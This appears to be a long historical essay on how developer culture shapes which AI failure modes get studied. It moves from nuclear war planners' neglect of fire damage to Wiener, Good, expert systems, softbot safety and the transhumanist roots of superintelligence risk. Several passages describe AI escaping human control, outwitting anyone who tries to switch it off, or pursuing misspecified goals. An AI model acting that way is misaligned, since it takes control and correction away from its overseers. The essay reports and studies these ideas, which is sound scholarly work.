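# How developer culture shapes which AI failure modes get anticipated and studied

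## What it means for a culture to shape which AI failures are studied

AI can fail in many ways. A hiring program may reject qualified applicants, a chatbot may flatter a user into a bad decision, and some researchers fear that a future system could escape human control. Each laboratory, company and research field concentrates on some of these failures and not others, depending partly on how its people were trained, who pays them, what tools they have and what they believe about the world. Sociologists and historians have traced this kind of selection in older technologies for decades, especially nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and their concepts also apply to AI.

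A *failure mode* is a way an AI system, or its use, can go wrong. A *threat model* is a stated account of what could cause harm, how, and to whom. *Developer culture* means the habits, values, incentives and standards of evidence shared among people who build or study AI.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case in which all three matter. A machine-learning model helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers wanted to rank patients by how ill they were and used each patient's health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias beforehand but did not see that their choice of stand-in had introduced it.

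Three people could examine that model and each see a different failure. An engineer checks whether it meets its specification. If it predicts costs very well, the failure mode is a badly chosen target, and the repair is a better measure of illness. A civil-rights auditor compares equally ill Black and white patients and finds that one group got less care. The auditor's failure mode is discrimination, and the threat model is that unequal spending harms a particular population through a hospital's software. A theorist of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, sees a machine pursuing a measurable substitute for what its makers wanted. The theorist's threat model is a much stronger system that does the same thing and harms everyone because nobody can correct it in time.

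All three descriptions fit the model, but they lead to different research. A laboratory where everyone used the same description would probably never do the research that the other two lead to.

### Five ideas about selective attention

*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, explains such differences by arguing that groups select which dangers to fear. Because nobody can fear everything, it argues, people fear what threatens their way of living together and what lets them blame those they already distrust. The Lele of central Africa, for example, lived among many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. Douglas and Wildavsky applied the same argument to American environmentalists, claiming that their loosely organized groups held together by warning against a corrupt outside world.

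Critics objected that this makes risk seem unreal. If a group fears pollution because the fear keeps the group together, the actual pollution plays no part in the explanation, and anyone can dismiss a warning by describing the people who give it. Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher on nuclear weapons, faced the same difficulty. Her *Response to My Critics* (2006) describes how she settled it by taking a realist view of physics and a social view of history. Bombs set cities on fire whatever anyone believes, but social causes explain why planners did or did not calculate the fire damage. On that view, a group can focus on a real danger for social reasons, and explaining its interest does not show that it is mistaken. Eden also tried to follow the sociologist David Bloor's rule that the same kinds of cause must explain both true and false beliefs. An account of AI research breaks that rule if it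 uses culture to explain only the beliefs of people its author disagrees with.

Karin Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology and found that the two sciences produce knowledge differently. Physicists spend much of their effort studying their own detectors and the errors in them, while molecular biologists who get a bad result tend to vary the procedure until something works. The title of another of her papers, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, refers to this contrast. An *epistemic culture* is the whole arrangement for making knowledge and settling what counts as known, so a result that persuades one laboratory may not be accepted as a finding in another.

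*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares the *sociotechnical imaginaries* of the United States and South Korea around nuclear power. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future reached through technology. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator that would contain a potentially runaway technology. In South Korea, the dominant picture was "atoms for development", and the state built it into its scientific and political practice. The two countries responded very differently to the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

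Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, explains that an imaginary differs from a story because states or powerful companies put money, infrastructure and policy behind it. Richter also concedes that the concept remains vague and that researchers apply it inconsistently. A whole nation does not share one imaginary. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* follows the South Korean town of Buan, where residents fought over a nuclear waste repository between 2003 and 2005. Local visions of a good future there stayed at the margins of national policy.

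An *organizational frame*, Eden's term, is smaller and more concrete. It is the way an organization defines its problems. Her definition, quoted in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006), covers "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", the strategies for solving them and the limits on acceptable solutions. Eden adapted the idea from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker. He starts from communities of practitioners, while she starts from an organization's history and goals, which lead it to recruit some kinds of expert and pass over others.

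The last idea, undone science, starts from the outsider's point of view. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored, although social movements or civil society groups often consider it worth doing. Undone science is easier to find than a blind spot nobody has noticed, because the people who want the research usually complain.

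The five would each examine the hospital model differently. Douglas and Wildavsky would ask whom the auditor and the theorist each blame, and what their groups gain by it. Knorr Cetina would look at what the auditor and the theorist each accept as proof that the model failed. Jasanoff and Kim would look for the picture of future medicine that a government had paid for. Eden would look for the office routine that made it natural to compute with billing data. Frickel and colleagues would look for a patients' group that had wanted an audit years earlier and found no one to fund it.

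### Why American planners calculated blast and left out fire

Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how an organization can know about a danger for half a century without calculating it. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents Eden's argument alongside declassified documents. In Eden's opening scenario, a 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima weapon, explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The blast crushes the Pentagon and knocks down nearby buildings. Heat ignites paper, wood and furniture over a much larger area, and within tens of minutes a single firestorm covers 40 to 65 square miles.

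In *City on Fire*, Eden (2004) calls it a "very conservative estimate" that the fires started by a modern nuclear weapon double the damage it does. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, which would mean four to 25 times the area, since area grows with the square of the radius. US war planners still counted only blast damage, so they underestimated how many civilians an attack would kill. Eden argued that this also allowed them to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed.

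Ignorance does not explain the omission. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) notes that nobody had predicted the firestorms in Japan, but that postwar investigators attributed most of the roughly 200,000 casualties there to burns. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city must be expected to cause a firestorm as far as four miles out.

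Eden traces the omission to bombing doctrine. American air officers entered the Second World War favouring precise attacks on particular factories and installations, for which high explosive was better suited than incendiaries, and they carried that outlook over to the atomic bomb. The physicist Harold Brode, who spent the first decades of his career refining predictions of nuclear blast, later reread the surveys from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005) reports that the surveyors expressed annoyance in several places that fire damage interfered with their assessment of blast.

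By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had a Vulnerability Number system, which rated targets so that planners could predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. Nuclear tests then supplied data for the system. Lewis (2005), who planned such tests until 1974, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* that engineers kept experiments on ignition apart from experiments on buildings to avoid unwanted interactions. Results from these "sterile" structures replaced the Japanese data, and attention to fire faded. Before a test on 17 March 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better. Cunningham's (2005) book review, *Whole World on Fire*, quotes the physicist Theodore Postol's complaint that everything had burned down and these people were worrying about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

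Senior officials objected to counting only blast when the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff drew up the first unified nuclear war plan in 1960. The secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, thought this might be inflating the number of weapons required. The Navy's chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, made the same criticism to President Eisenhower. The planning staff answered in a 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", and kept counting only blast.

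In 1983 Brode and his colleague Richard Small reported that fire damage could be predicted about as reliably as blast damage, despite uncertainties such as the weather. The Defense Nuclear Agency paid for a method that would have included both in the war plan. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the work. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", meaning that it made the damage worse but nobody needed to measure it.

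The planners said they gave fire less attention than blast for physical reasons, and defence scientists still give that explanation. Frankel and colleagues write that fire was difficult to quantify, while blast was more tractable. Zimmerman (2005), in a hostile review titled *Whole World on Fire*, points out that no reliable method for computing mass fires existed until the 1980s. Both statements are true, but the planners were partly responsible for the lack of a method. Brode thinks that the same effort applied earlier to fire might have changed the first attempts at targeting. Those who called fire unpredictable also modelled it differently, as spreading from point to point, while Brode and Postol analysed the whole burning region at once.

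Eden concedes that she treated the physics as settled while people were still arguing about it. If Brode and Postol are wrong, the planners left out something they really could not compute, and much of the puzzle disappears.

Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, also weighs bureaucratic and moral explanations. The Air Force may have ignored fire because doing so justified more bombs. Eden rejects that reading, and both Brode and Lewis, who were insiders, doubt that there was any conspiracy. One of Burr's documents gives some reason to question their view. In 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" one of its own studies and destroyed every copy. The study had found that smaller weapons could do the job if all the effects of a nuclear explosion were counted. Self-interest probably mattered more than Eden allows, even if it was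 not the main cause. Hughes suggests instead that planners could not bear to think about firestorms, or feared that the public could not. Eden looked for signs of such sensitivity and found none.

Her own explanation remains, which is that an early judgement that fire involved too many variables became a frame. That frame shaped what the Air Force tested and whom it hired, and each new set of blast data made the next one easier to get. Tractability explains the choice of the late 1940s well, but it explains less well why hardly anyone tried to make fire tractable for three decades, and it explains poorly the cancellation, when a method was nearly ready. Bakich's short review, *Whole World on Fire*, adds that frames resist change most when keeping them does little harm or the harm is slow to appear, and in this case there was no nuclear war to show the planners their error.

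### Four channels of influence

The case shows four ways a culture can affect research, and each leaves evidence a historian can look for.

Membership is the earliest way a culture shapes what gets studied. Brode notes that civil engineers with experience in structural dynamics helped design the early targeting method, and that no comparable experts on fire took part. Fire could go unstudied without anyone forbidding it, because the people who would have studied it were absent.

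A culture's standards of evidence then determine which of its members' findings are accepted. The planners wanted fire damage to be as predictable as they expected blast damage to be, so they did not accept a rough estimate, even of a very large effect. Scientific agreement alone would not have been enough either. In CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, Eden argues that physicists' understanding changes nothing until it enters the algorithms that war planners use.

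Funding is the third way a culture shapes which failures are studied. Frankel and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States spent at least eight trillion dollars (in 2012 prices) on its nuclear arsenal up to 1996, with less than half of one percent going to research on the weapons' effects. Within that research, blast had what they call "healthy funding".

Existing measures reinforce a culture's choice of which failures to study, because a number that already exists is easy to improve and report. Planners had a Vulnerability Number for blast but none for fire. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where developers test models for accuracy, fairness or safety because benchmarks for these exist. Harm to people also depends on the hospital, the staff and the incentives around the model, for which no benchmark exists.

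Kroll and colleagues criticize selectiveness in which AI failures get studied, but they are selective too. They quote the charge that AI safety researchers have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions", and they come from safety science, a tradition that learned its lessons from accidents that had already happened. They decline to consider dangers from hypothetical future systems at all. That decision may be right, but by Bloor's rule it needs a cultural explanation as much as the opposite decision does.

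### Rival explanations and how to test them

It is easy to credit culture for which dangers people study, but there are two simpler explanations. People may study a danger because it is more serious than the others, or because it is easier to study, as Frankel and colleagues say of blast. Either could be true of any AI failure mode, and often the explanation will be a mixture. Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations.

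One way to test whether culture shapes attention is to compare groups that face the same technology. If attention depends on how serious or tractable a failure is, two groups with similar machines and the same information should worry about similar things. Jasanoff and Kim's nuclear comparison is an imperfect test of this sort. Both countries ran reactors and learned of the same accidents, but countries also differ in wealth, energy supply and politics, so the stakes may not have been equal. Eden's study has no such comparison. She asked historians about British planners and a few retired generals about Soviet ones, but got nothing firm, and she describes such a comparison as perhaps the most important extension of her work.

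The timing of attention is also evidence of what drives it. If people study a failure because it is serious, attention should rise after an accident or a discovery. If they study it because it is tractable, attention should rise after a new method. If attention rises when a new kind of person or a new funder arrives, culture is the better guess. Fire damage from nuclear weapons doesn't fit the first two patterns, because neither the firestorms of 1945 nor Brode and Small's 1983 study brought fire into the nuclear war plan.

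Records of decisions show the reasons people gave before they knew how things would turn out, which is why the 1961 study is valuable. Such records have gaps, though, and censors removed large parts of that study before its release. People also give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. A memo that calls a danger "intractable" may be poor evidence about the danger, but it is evidence about the culture because it shows what its writer thought colleagues would accept.

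Some predictions also failed. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away, and over the following months satellites failed because the explosion had added radiation to the belts around the Earth. Frankel and colleagues count both effects among the programme's great surprises. Over the next two decades the military worked hard to protect its own equipment from electromagnetic pulses. Nobody made a comparable effort for civilian power grids, although the first visible damage had been to street lights. The seriousness of the effects explains why research began after the test better than it explains why the research stopped where the military's responsibilities did.

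For AI, tractability will be the harder rival explanation to rule out, because culture and tractability reinforce each other. A problem is easier to study when it has twenty years of data sets, benchmarks and trained specialists behind it, and somebody chose to fund that work. So the useful question is usually when a problem became tractable and who wanted it to be.

### Silbey's warning about safety culture

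Many managers have concluded that if culture shapes which dangers people see, the remedy is to install a better culture. Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted more than 2,250 articles that referred to "safety culture" between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before and none before 1980. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, argues that managers can change an organization's culture by changing its shared practices, which do the most to shape it.

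*Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) reviews research on safety culture and sorts it by how writers define culture. Some treat it as an attitude that causes safe or unsafe behaviour, and others as a feature that managers can engineer. Silbey, a sociologist, defends a third view, that culture emerges from what people do together and from the system they do it in, so nobody can use it as an instrument to prevent accidents. She also objects on political grounds. Programmes to improve safety culture usually measure the attitudes of individual workers, often those with the least authority, and hold them responsible for the outcome. This approach leaves out unequal power, conflicting interests and the option of doing without a dangerous technology.

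Her argument may be too strong if it means that practices make no difference. A rule requiring experiments on buildings to include fire would have changed what the Air Force knew. But her argument is still a reason not to speak of "the culture" of an AI company as if everyone there shared it, or to assume that a change of attitude would be enough. In 1960 Secretary of Defense Gates, the head of the Navy and President Eisenhower's science adviser all saw that the war plan left out fire. But Gates had only weeks left in office, Eisenhower thought the plan excessive but was leaving too, and the planning staff kept its method.

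## 1950 to 1999: university and military laboratories and the failures they foresaw

The first funding for AI in the United States came partly from a charity and from industry, but the military soon became the main sponsor. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation in 1955 to fund a summer workshop on machine intelligence. The foundation had doubts but gave $7,500, largely because Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had joined the proposal. Meanwhile the Air Force, through RAND, was funding the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in symbolic logic.

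In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI group at MIT after the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory offered them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Much more funding followed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran it, argued that AI would lead to better command-and-control systems. But he set few specific objectives, and researchers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford mostly chose their own problems.

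Researchers often chose problems on which anyone could recognize success. John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, in their obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990), likened games to the fruit flies of genetics because a computer's play is easy to compare with a person's. A program failed if it lost a game or could not find a proof.

After 1969, when Congress restricted the Pentagon to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use, failure increasingly meant missing a target. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand speech. One of them, Harpy, came close to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. Some managers judged the project a failure, and the agency ended it. When large-scale funding for speech research resumed in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand and compared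 systems every year. The National Research Council notes that AI's social and ethical implications were controversial, but the funding disputes it describes are about performance and military usefulness.

### Wiener, Samuel and the bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worried about machines that performed well. His lecture *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* published in May 1960, began with an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that a machine could do more than what someone had put into it, and that its makers might not understand its strategy until long after it had finished the task.

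That delay matters most when the machine's goal is slightly wrong. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war must practise on war games because there are too few real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if that destroys the country. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire".

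Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. *The Original AI Doomer* (Pessimists Archive) quotes his main point, that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were its programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had written.

Wiener had partly invited Arthur Samuel's reply, that machines have no will of their own, by comparing them to clever slaves and reviving Samuel Butler's Victorian prediction that machines would take control. The reply works against the slave comparison but hardly addresses the bottle factory example, in which the factory bankrupts its owner by doing what he told it to do, under rules he approved.

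The two men's working lives explain some of the difference. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum traces Wiener's ideas to his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to aim at where an aircraft will be, and people calculate that too slowly, so Wiener spent years working on machines that act before a person can. After the war he decided he had a duty to warn the public, and in 1947 he published his refusal to share a wartime report with an engineer working on guided missiles.

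Samuel worked on electron tubes before he worked on computers. At IBM he worked on the memory of the company's 701 computer and raised the average time between failures to half an hour. That experience may have made it hard for him to imagine a machine that nobody could stop. IBM also had computers to sell. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's president arranged for shareholders to see the checkers program and correctly predicted that the share price would rise 15 points. IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, reports that grand talk about AI had frightened IBM's customers. That is weak evidence, but IBM did produce an internal report in about 1960 arguing strongly against broad support for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) told social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

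Samuel was probably sincere. McCarthy and Feigenbaum remembered him as objective, and as realistic about how far machines were from human intelligence. He had also done war work, on radar, so the war alone cannot explain why Wiener was alarmed and he was not. Not everyone who built learning machines shared Samuel's view of them. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that pattern recognition researchers in the early 1950s often valued machine learning for its apparent "originality", the quality that worried Wiener.

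Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 and later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. The dates do not quite fit, because in 1949 Wiener had already drafted an article for the *New York Times*, which never ran it, warning that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

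### Good's proviso and Weizenbaum's refusal

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, took the argument further in 1965. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

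Good's argument for an intelligence explosion fails if better designs become harder to find faster than the designers become cleverer, because progress then slows. He gave no measurements, and in 1965 nobody could have supplied them. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* credits him with proposing in 1970 an association to study the consequences of superhuman machines, and with noticing that a machine might outwit anyone who tried to switch it off. Transhumanists took up the idea of an explosion decades later, and it then reached official documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose references include both Good and Wiener. Laboratories in the 1960s could do little with the idea, which largely explains why they neglected it, but is less of an explanation for their neglect of Wiener's bottle factory, which needed no superhuman machine.

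Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to systems his colleagues could already build or hoped to build soon. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences into questions. His secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could. He also warned that institutions were coming to rely on programs so large that nobody understood them or took responsibility for them. He attacked ARPA's speech project because he thought it would lead to voice-controlled weapons and easier wiretapping.

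McCarthy, by then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, titled his review of Weizenbaum's book *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He found Weizenbaum moralistic and incoherent, and feared that officials could use such a vague notion of immoral research to stop any research they disliked. He wrote that automated therapy would be moral if it cured people, although computer science was not capable of it.

McCarthy judged a program by whether it worked. Weizenbaum thought some programs might do more harm if they worked, a concern that no performance test could have refuted. ARPA funded both men's laboratories, so the source of their funding cannot explain the disagreement. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, which may better explain his distrust of experts who did not ask what their work was for.

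### Why expert systems broke, and whom their builders blamed

By the late 1970s many AI researchers were building *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from a human specialist. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed between 1972 and 1980, advised doctors on infections. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) says that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die from loss of fluid long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but did not represent events happening to a patient over time.

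Builders called a system *brittle* when it could match specialists on the cases its rules covered but failed absurdly just outside them, with no sign that anything had changed. Brittleness also mattered commercially, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make an expensive program useless. Builders usually tried to fix it by adding more knowledge. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down, in an enormous number of separate statements, the common sense that such programs lacked.

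The anthropologist Diana Forsythe concluded that expert systems were likely to be brittle because of how their builders understood and collected knowledge. From 1986 she spent years as a participant observer in American laboratories that built these systems, many of them for medicine. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, often over many sessions, and turned the answers into rules. The engineers treated knowledge as something a single person holds consciously and can put into words. They rarely watched specialists at work, so they missed what specialists did without noticing and what they learned from nurses or files. The engineers complained that interviewing was slow and hoped to automate it.

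She found the same habit in how the engineers described their own jobs. *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993) reports that they said their work was building systems, but spent their days on meetings, email, teaching, raising money and keeping the machines running. They did not count much of this as real work. People who leave such tasks out when describing their own work may well leave them out of a model of a doctor's.

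When a hospital did not use a finished system, the builders tended to say that doctors feared computers or needed training. Forsythe named this habit in the title of her 1992 paper, *Blaming the User in Medical Informatics*. The builders judged a system mainly by whether its conclusions matched an expert's, so a program could pass every test and be useless on a ward without anyone in the laboratory counting that as the program's failure. The National Research Council came close to this view when it wrote that expert systems represented a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure of technology, and that they helped users who understood their limits.

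Forsythe studied a few laboratories and had no comparison group, so she could not show that engineers would have built more robust systems if they had observed specialists at work. The limits of computers at the time also favored rules, but those limits do not explain why the builders blamed the doctors.

### Suchman's photocopier and Agre's notebooks

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a new photocopier that customers had complained was too complicated. One of her films from the early 1980s shows two scientists, who could hardly be called untrained, struggling with it. One of them was Allen Newell, co-author of the Logic Theorist.

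In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman examined a computerized help system for a copier. The system inferred what users were trying to do from the buttons they pressed and the covers they opened, and displayed the next instruction. She filmed people using it in pairs, so that they would talk about what they were doing, and laid out each session in columns that separated what the machine could detect from what it could not. It could detect almost none of the conversation. If two people misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that fitted it, the machine moved on to the next instruction, and they discovered the mistake several steps later.

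The designers had assumed that people follow a plan, and that a machine could therefore tell from the plan what they were doing. Suchman argued that people consult a plan and adjust it as circumstances change. By her account, improving the machine's guess at the user's plan would help only a little, because the machine still could not detect most of what went wrong. Her evidence came from a handful of sessions with one kind of machine, but it located the failure in the interaction between user and machine, which a test of either alone would miss.

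Philip Agre, himself an AI researcher, tried to bring similar ideas into the field. As a graduate student at MIT in the 1980s, he filled notebooks with descriptions of ordinary routines and found little in them that resembled planning as AI researchers understood it. With David Chapman, he built Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to the current situation without first constructing a plan.

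Agre's essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) explains why this was so hard. His training had taught him to read every text as a specification for a program, and when he first opened books of philosophy and social theory, they seemed merely vague. His colleagues had the same training. They wanted to know what an idea would let them build, and they hardly recognized an objection unless it came with a program. Agre thought that a reformer needed to both build systems and practice criticism. He left AI for the social study of computing. His essay is one man's account of his own disappointment, and colleagues might have replied that Pengi did not do enough to persuade them, though that reply would still judge his ideas by what they could be used to build, which was the standard he was describing.

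### Two sets of experts on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. The same year DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI and fast computers. Its applications included a battle-management system for the Navy.

David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked for the Navy, joined a Pentagon panel on computing for the missile shield and resigned in June 1985. In the essays *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could ever trust the shield's software. A bridge that carries ten tons will carry nine, but a program can work for one input and fail for a slightly different one, so engineers have to find its errors through use. The shield's software would get its first real use in a nuclear war, which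 would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Programmers also could not know in advance what enemy warheads and decoys would look like. Parnas doubted that AI would help, because rules copied from human experts were incomplete and behaved unpredictably.

Physicists foresaw that the same system could also fail because its lasers were too weak or because cheap decoys fooled its sensors. An American Physical Society panel reported in 1987 that the proposed beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality.

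Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) explains why governments listened to physicists first. Physicists had laws and accepted calculations, so they could give officials a number that opponents found hard to dispute. Computer specialists mostly had to rely on their experience of projects that ran late and broke down. Licklider warned in 1969 that planners were underestimating the software for an earlier missile defence, but he had no comparable way to prove it. Slayton argues that such warnings became more persuasive as software engineering developed its own methods and standards. Physicists and computer specialists belonged to different epistemic cultures, and each group found the faults its training had taught it to demonstrate.

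Some computer scientists disagreed with Parnas. A Pentagon advisory group reported in late 1985 that the software was feasible if designers split the system into loosely connected parts, so that one failure would not spread. The two sides disagreed partly about what counted as adequate. Parnas wanted grounds for trusting the system in its first battle, and the group thought testing and simulation could provide enough assurance. Pentagon funding does not fully explain the disagreement, because the Pentagon was also paying Parnas, and he did not object to military work in general.

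### A call to arms that few answered

By the 1990s researchers were building *softbots*, programs that independently carried out instructions on a computer network. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked what would happen if a softbot told to free some disk space deleted irreplaceable files. Their title came from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They feared that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them safe, and they subtitled the paper "a call to arms".

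They offered two kinds of instruction. *Dont-disturb* names a condition, and anything that satisfies it at the start must still satisfy it after each of the agent's actions. The agent need not repair damage that was already there, which keeps any set of these rules consistent. *Restore* is weaker. It applies only when the agent has finished, and a direct order overrides it, though no order overrides dont-disturb.

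Suppose the condition is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. Before adding a step to its plan, the agent checks whether the step could break the condition. Deleting an uncopied file would break it, so the agent can copy the file first or look for another way to free the space. If neither is possible, it refuses the order. Each check is quick to compute. The method is weak because it assumes that the agent knows everything relevant, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has a predictable result. It also requires somebody to think of the condition beforehand. Weld and Etzioni admitted most of this and ended their paper with a long list of open questions, including how their work related to the existing field of software safety.

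They came close to Wiener's problem of the machine that follows instructions literally, but they cited a 1942 story by Asimov and neither Wiener nor Good. They spent one paragraph on the approach Agre had worked on, describing it as a way of building "reactive" agents that designers would have to re-engineer for each new goal. The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation helped fund the research, so military money did not prevent people from asking about harm.

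Few researchers took up Weld and Etzioni's call. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) published an explicit response, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, seven years later. Burden and colleagues discussed Good and several futurists in their account of pre-2000 thinking about AI's dangers, but left out Weld and Etzioni. The call probably drew little response partly because few softbots could do much damage in 1994 and the method did not suit an uncertain world. But speech recognition had also been hard, and DARPA had paid for shared test material and yearly comparisons that showed every laboratory in that field how it was doing, while researchers who wanted to build a less harmful agent had no such test.

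## 1990s to 2014: transhumanist mailing lists and the threat of a misaligned superintelligence

While few AI researchers took up Weld and Etzioni's question about harmful softbots, a group of enthusiasts outside the universities was discussing far more powerful machines on the Extropians mailing list. The list was for *transhumanists*, who think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Over about eight years, some 2,000 people posted roughly 130,000 messages on subjects including cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars, politics and AI. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought an argument that some of them had helped to develop to a wide public in his book *Superintelligence*. He warned that a machine much cleverer than people might destroy them if it was *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differed from the ones its makers intended.

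### From the Extropians to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 19-year-old, was one of the Extropians who wanted less talk and more work. In *LIST*, an April 1999 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) invited them to join a second list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The Singularity was the moment when superhuman intelligence would make technology advance so quickly that human life changed beyond recognition.

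He described the Extropians as very intelligent people who enjoyed "anarchocapitalistic ethics", the idea of a society run by markets without a state, but had no resources to do anything. He hoped to attract AI researchers, science-fiction writers and Internet tycoons. Because the group had many intelligent people but little money, he would relax his standards for any millionaire with a slight interest. The new list excluded discussion of ethics and of whether a future was desirable in principle, though members could briefly cite an ethical objection to a specific proposal. He sent them back to the Extropians for anything longer.

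These were one young man's rules, and he wrote that other members might disagree. Still, they show a community deciding in advance which questions were practical. Someone who thought the Singularity itself might be a mistake would have had little opportunity to say so.

Yudkowsky soon became the best-known person saying something close to that. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4, another list he split off from the Extropians. It was named for "shock level 4", the most startling technologies anyone could imagine. Members argued about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly capable as a person, would be safe by default, and Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. The memoir's writer eventually agreed, though others never did. The memoir is vague about dates and about who belonged to which list, so it is better evidence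 of what people argued about than of when.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build advanced AI and make it safe. According to Burden and colleagues, he expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would quickly gain nearly absolute physical power over the world, so he thought its makers had to make it "Friendly", or reliably benevolent, beforehand. He later proposed that such a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed, but he left open how much agreement was enough. The institute eventually stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and focused on its dangers, though Burden and colleagues could not date the change. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

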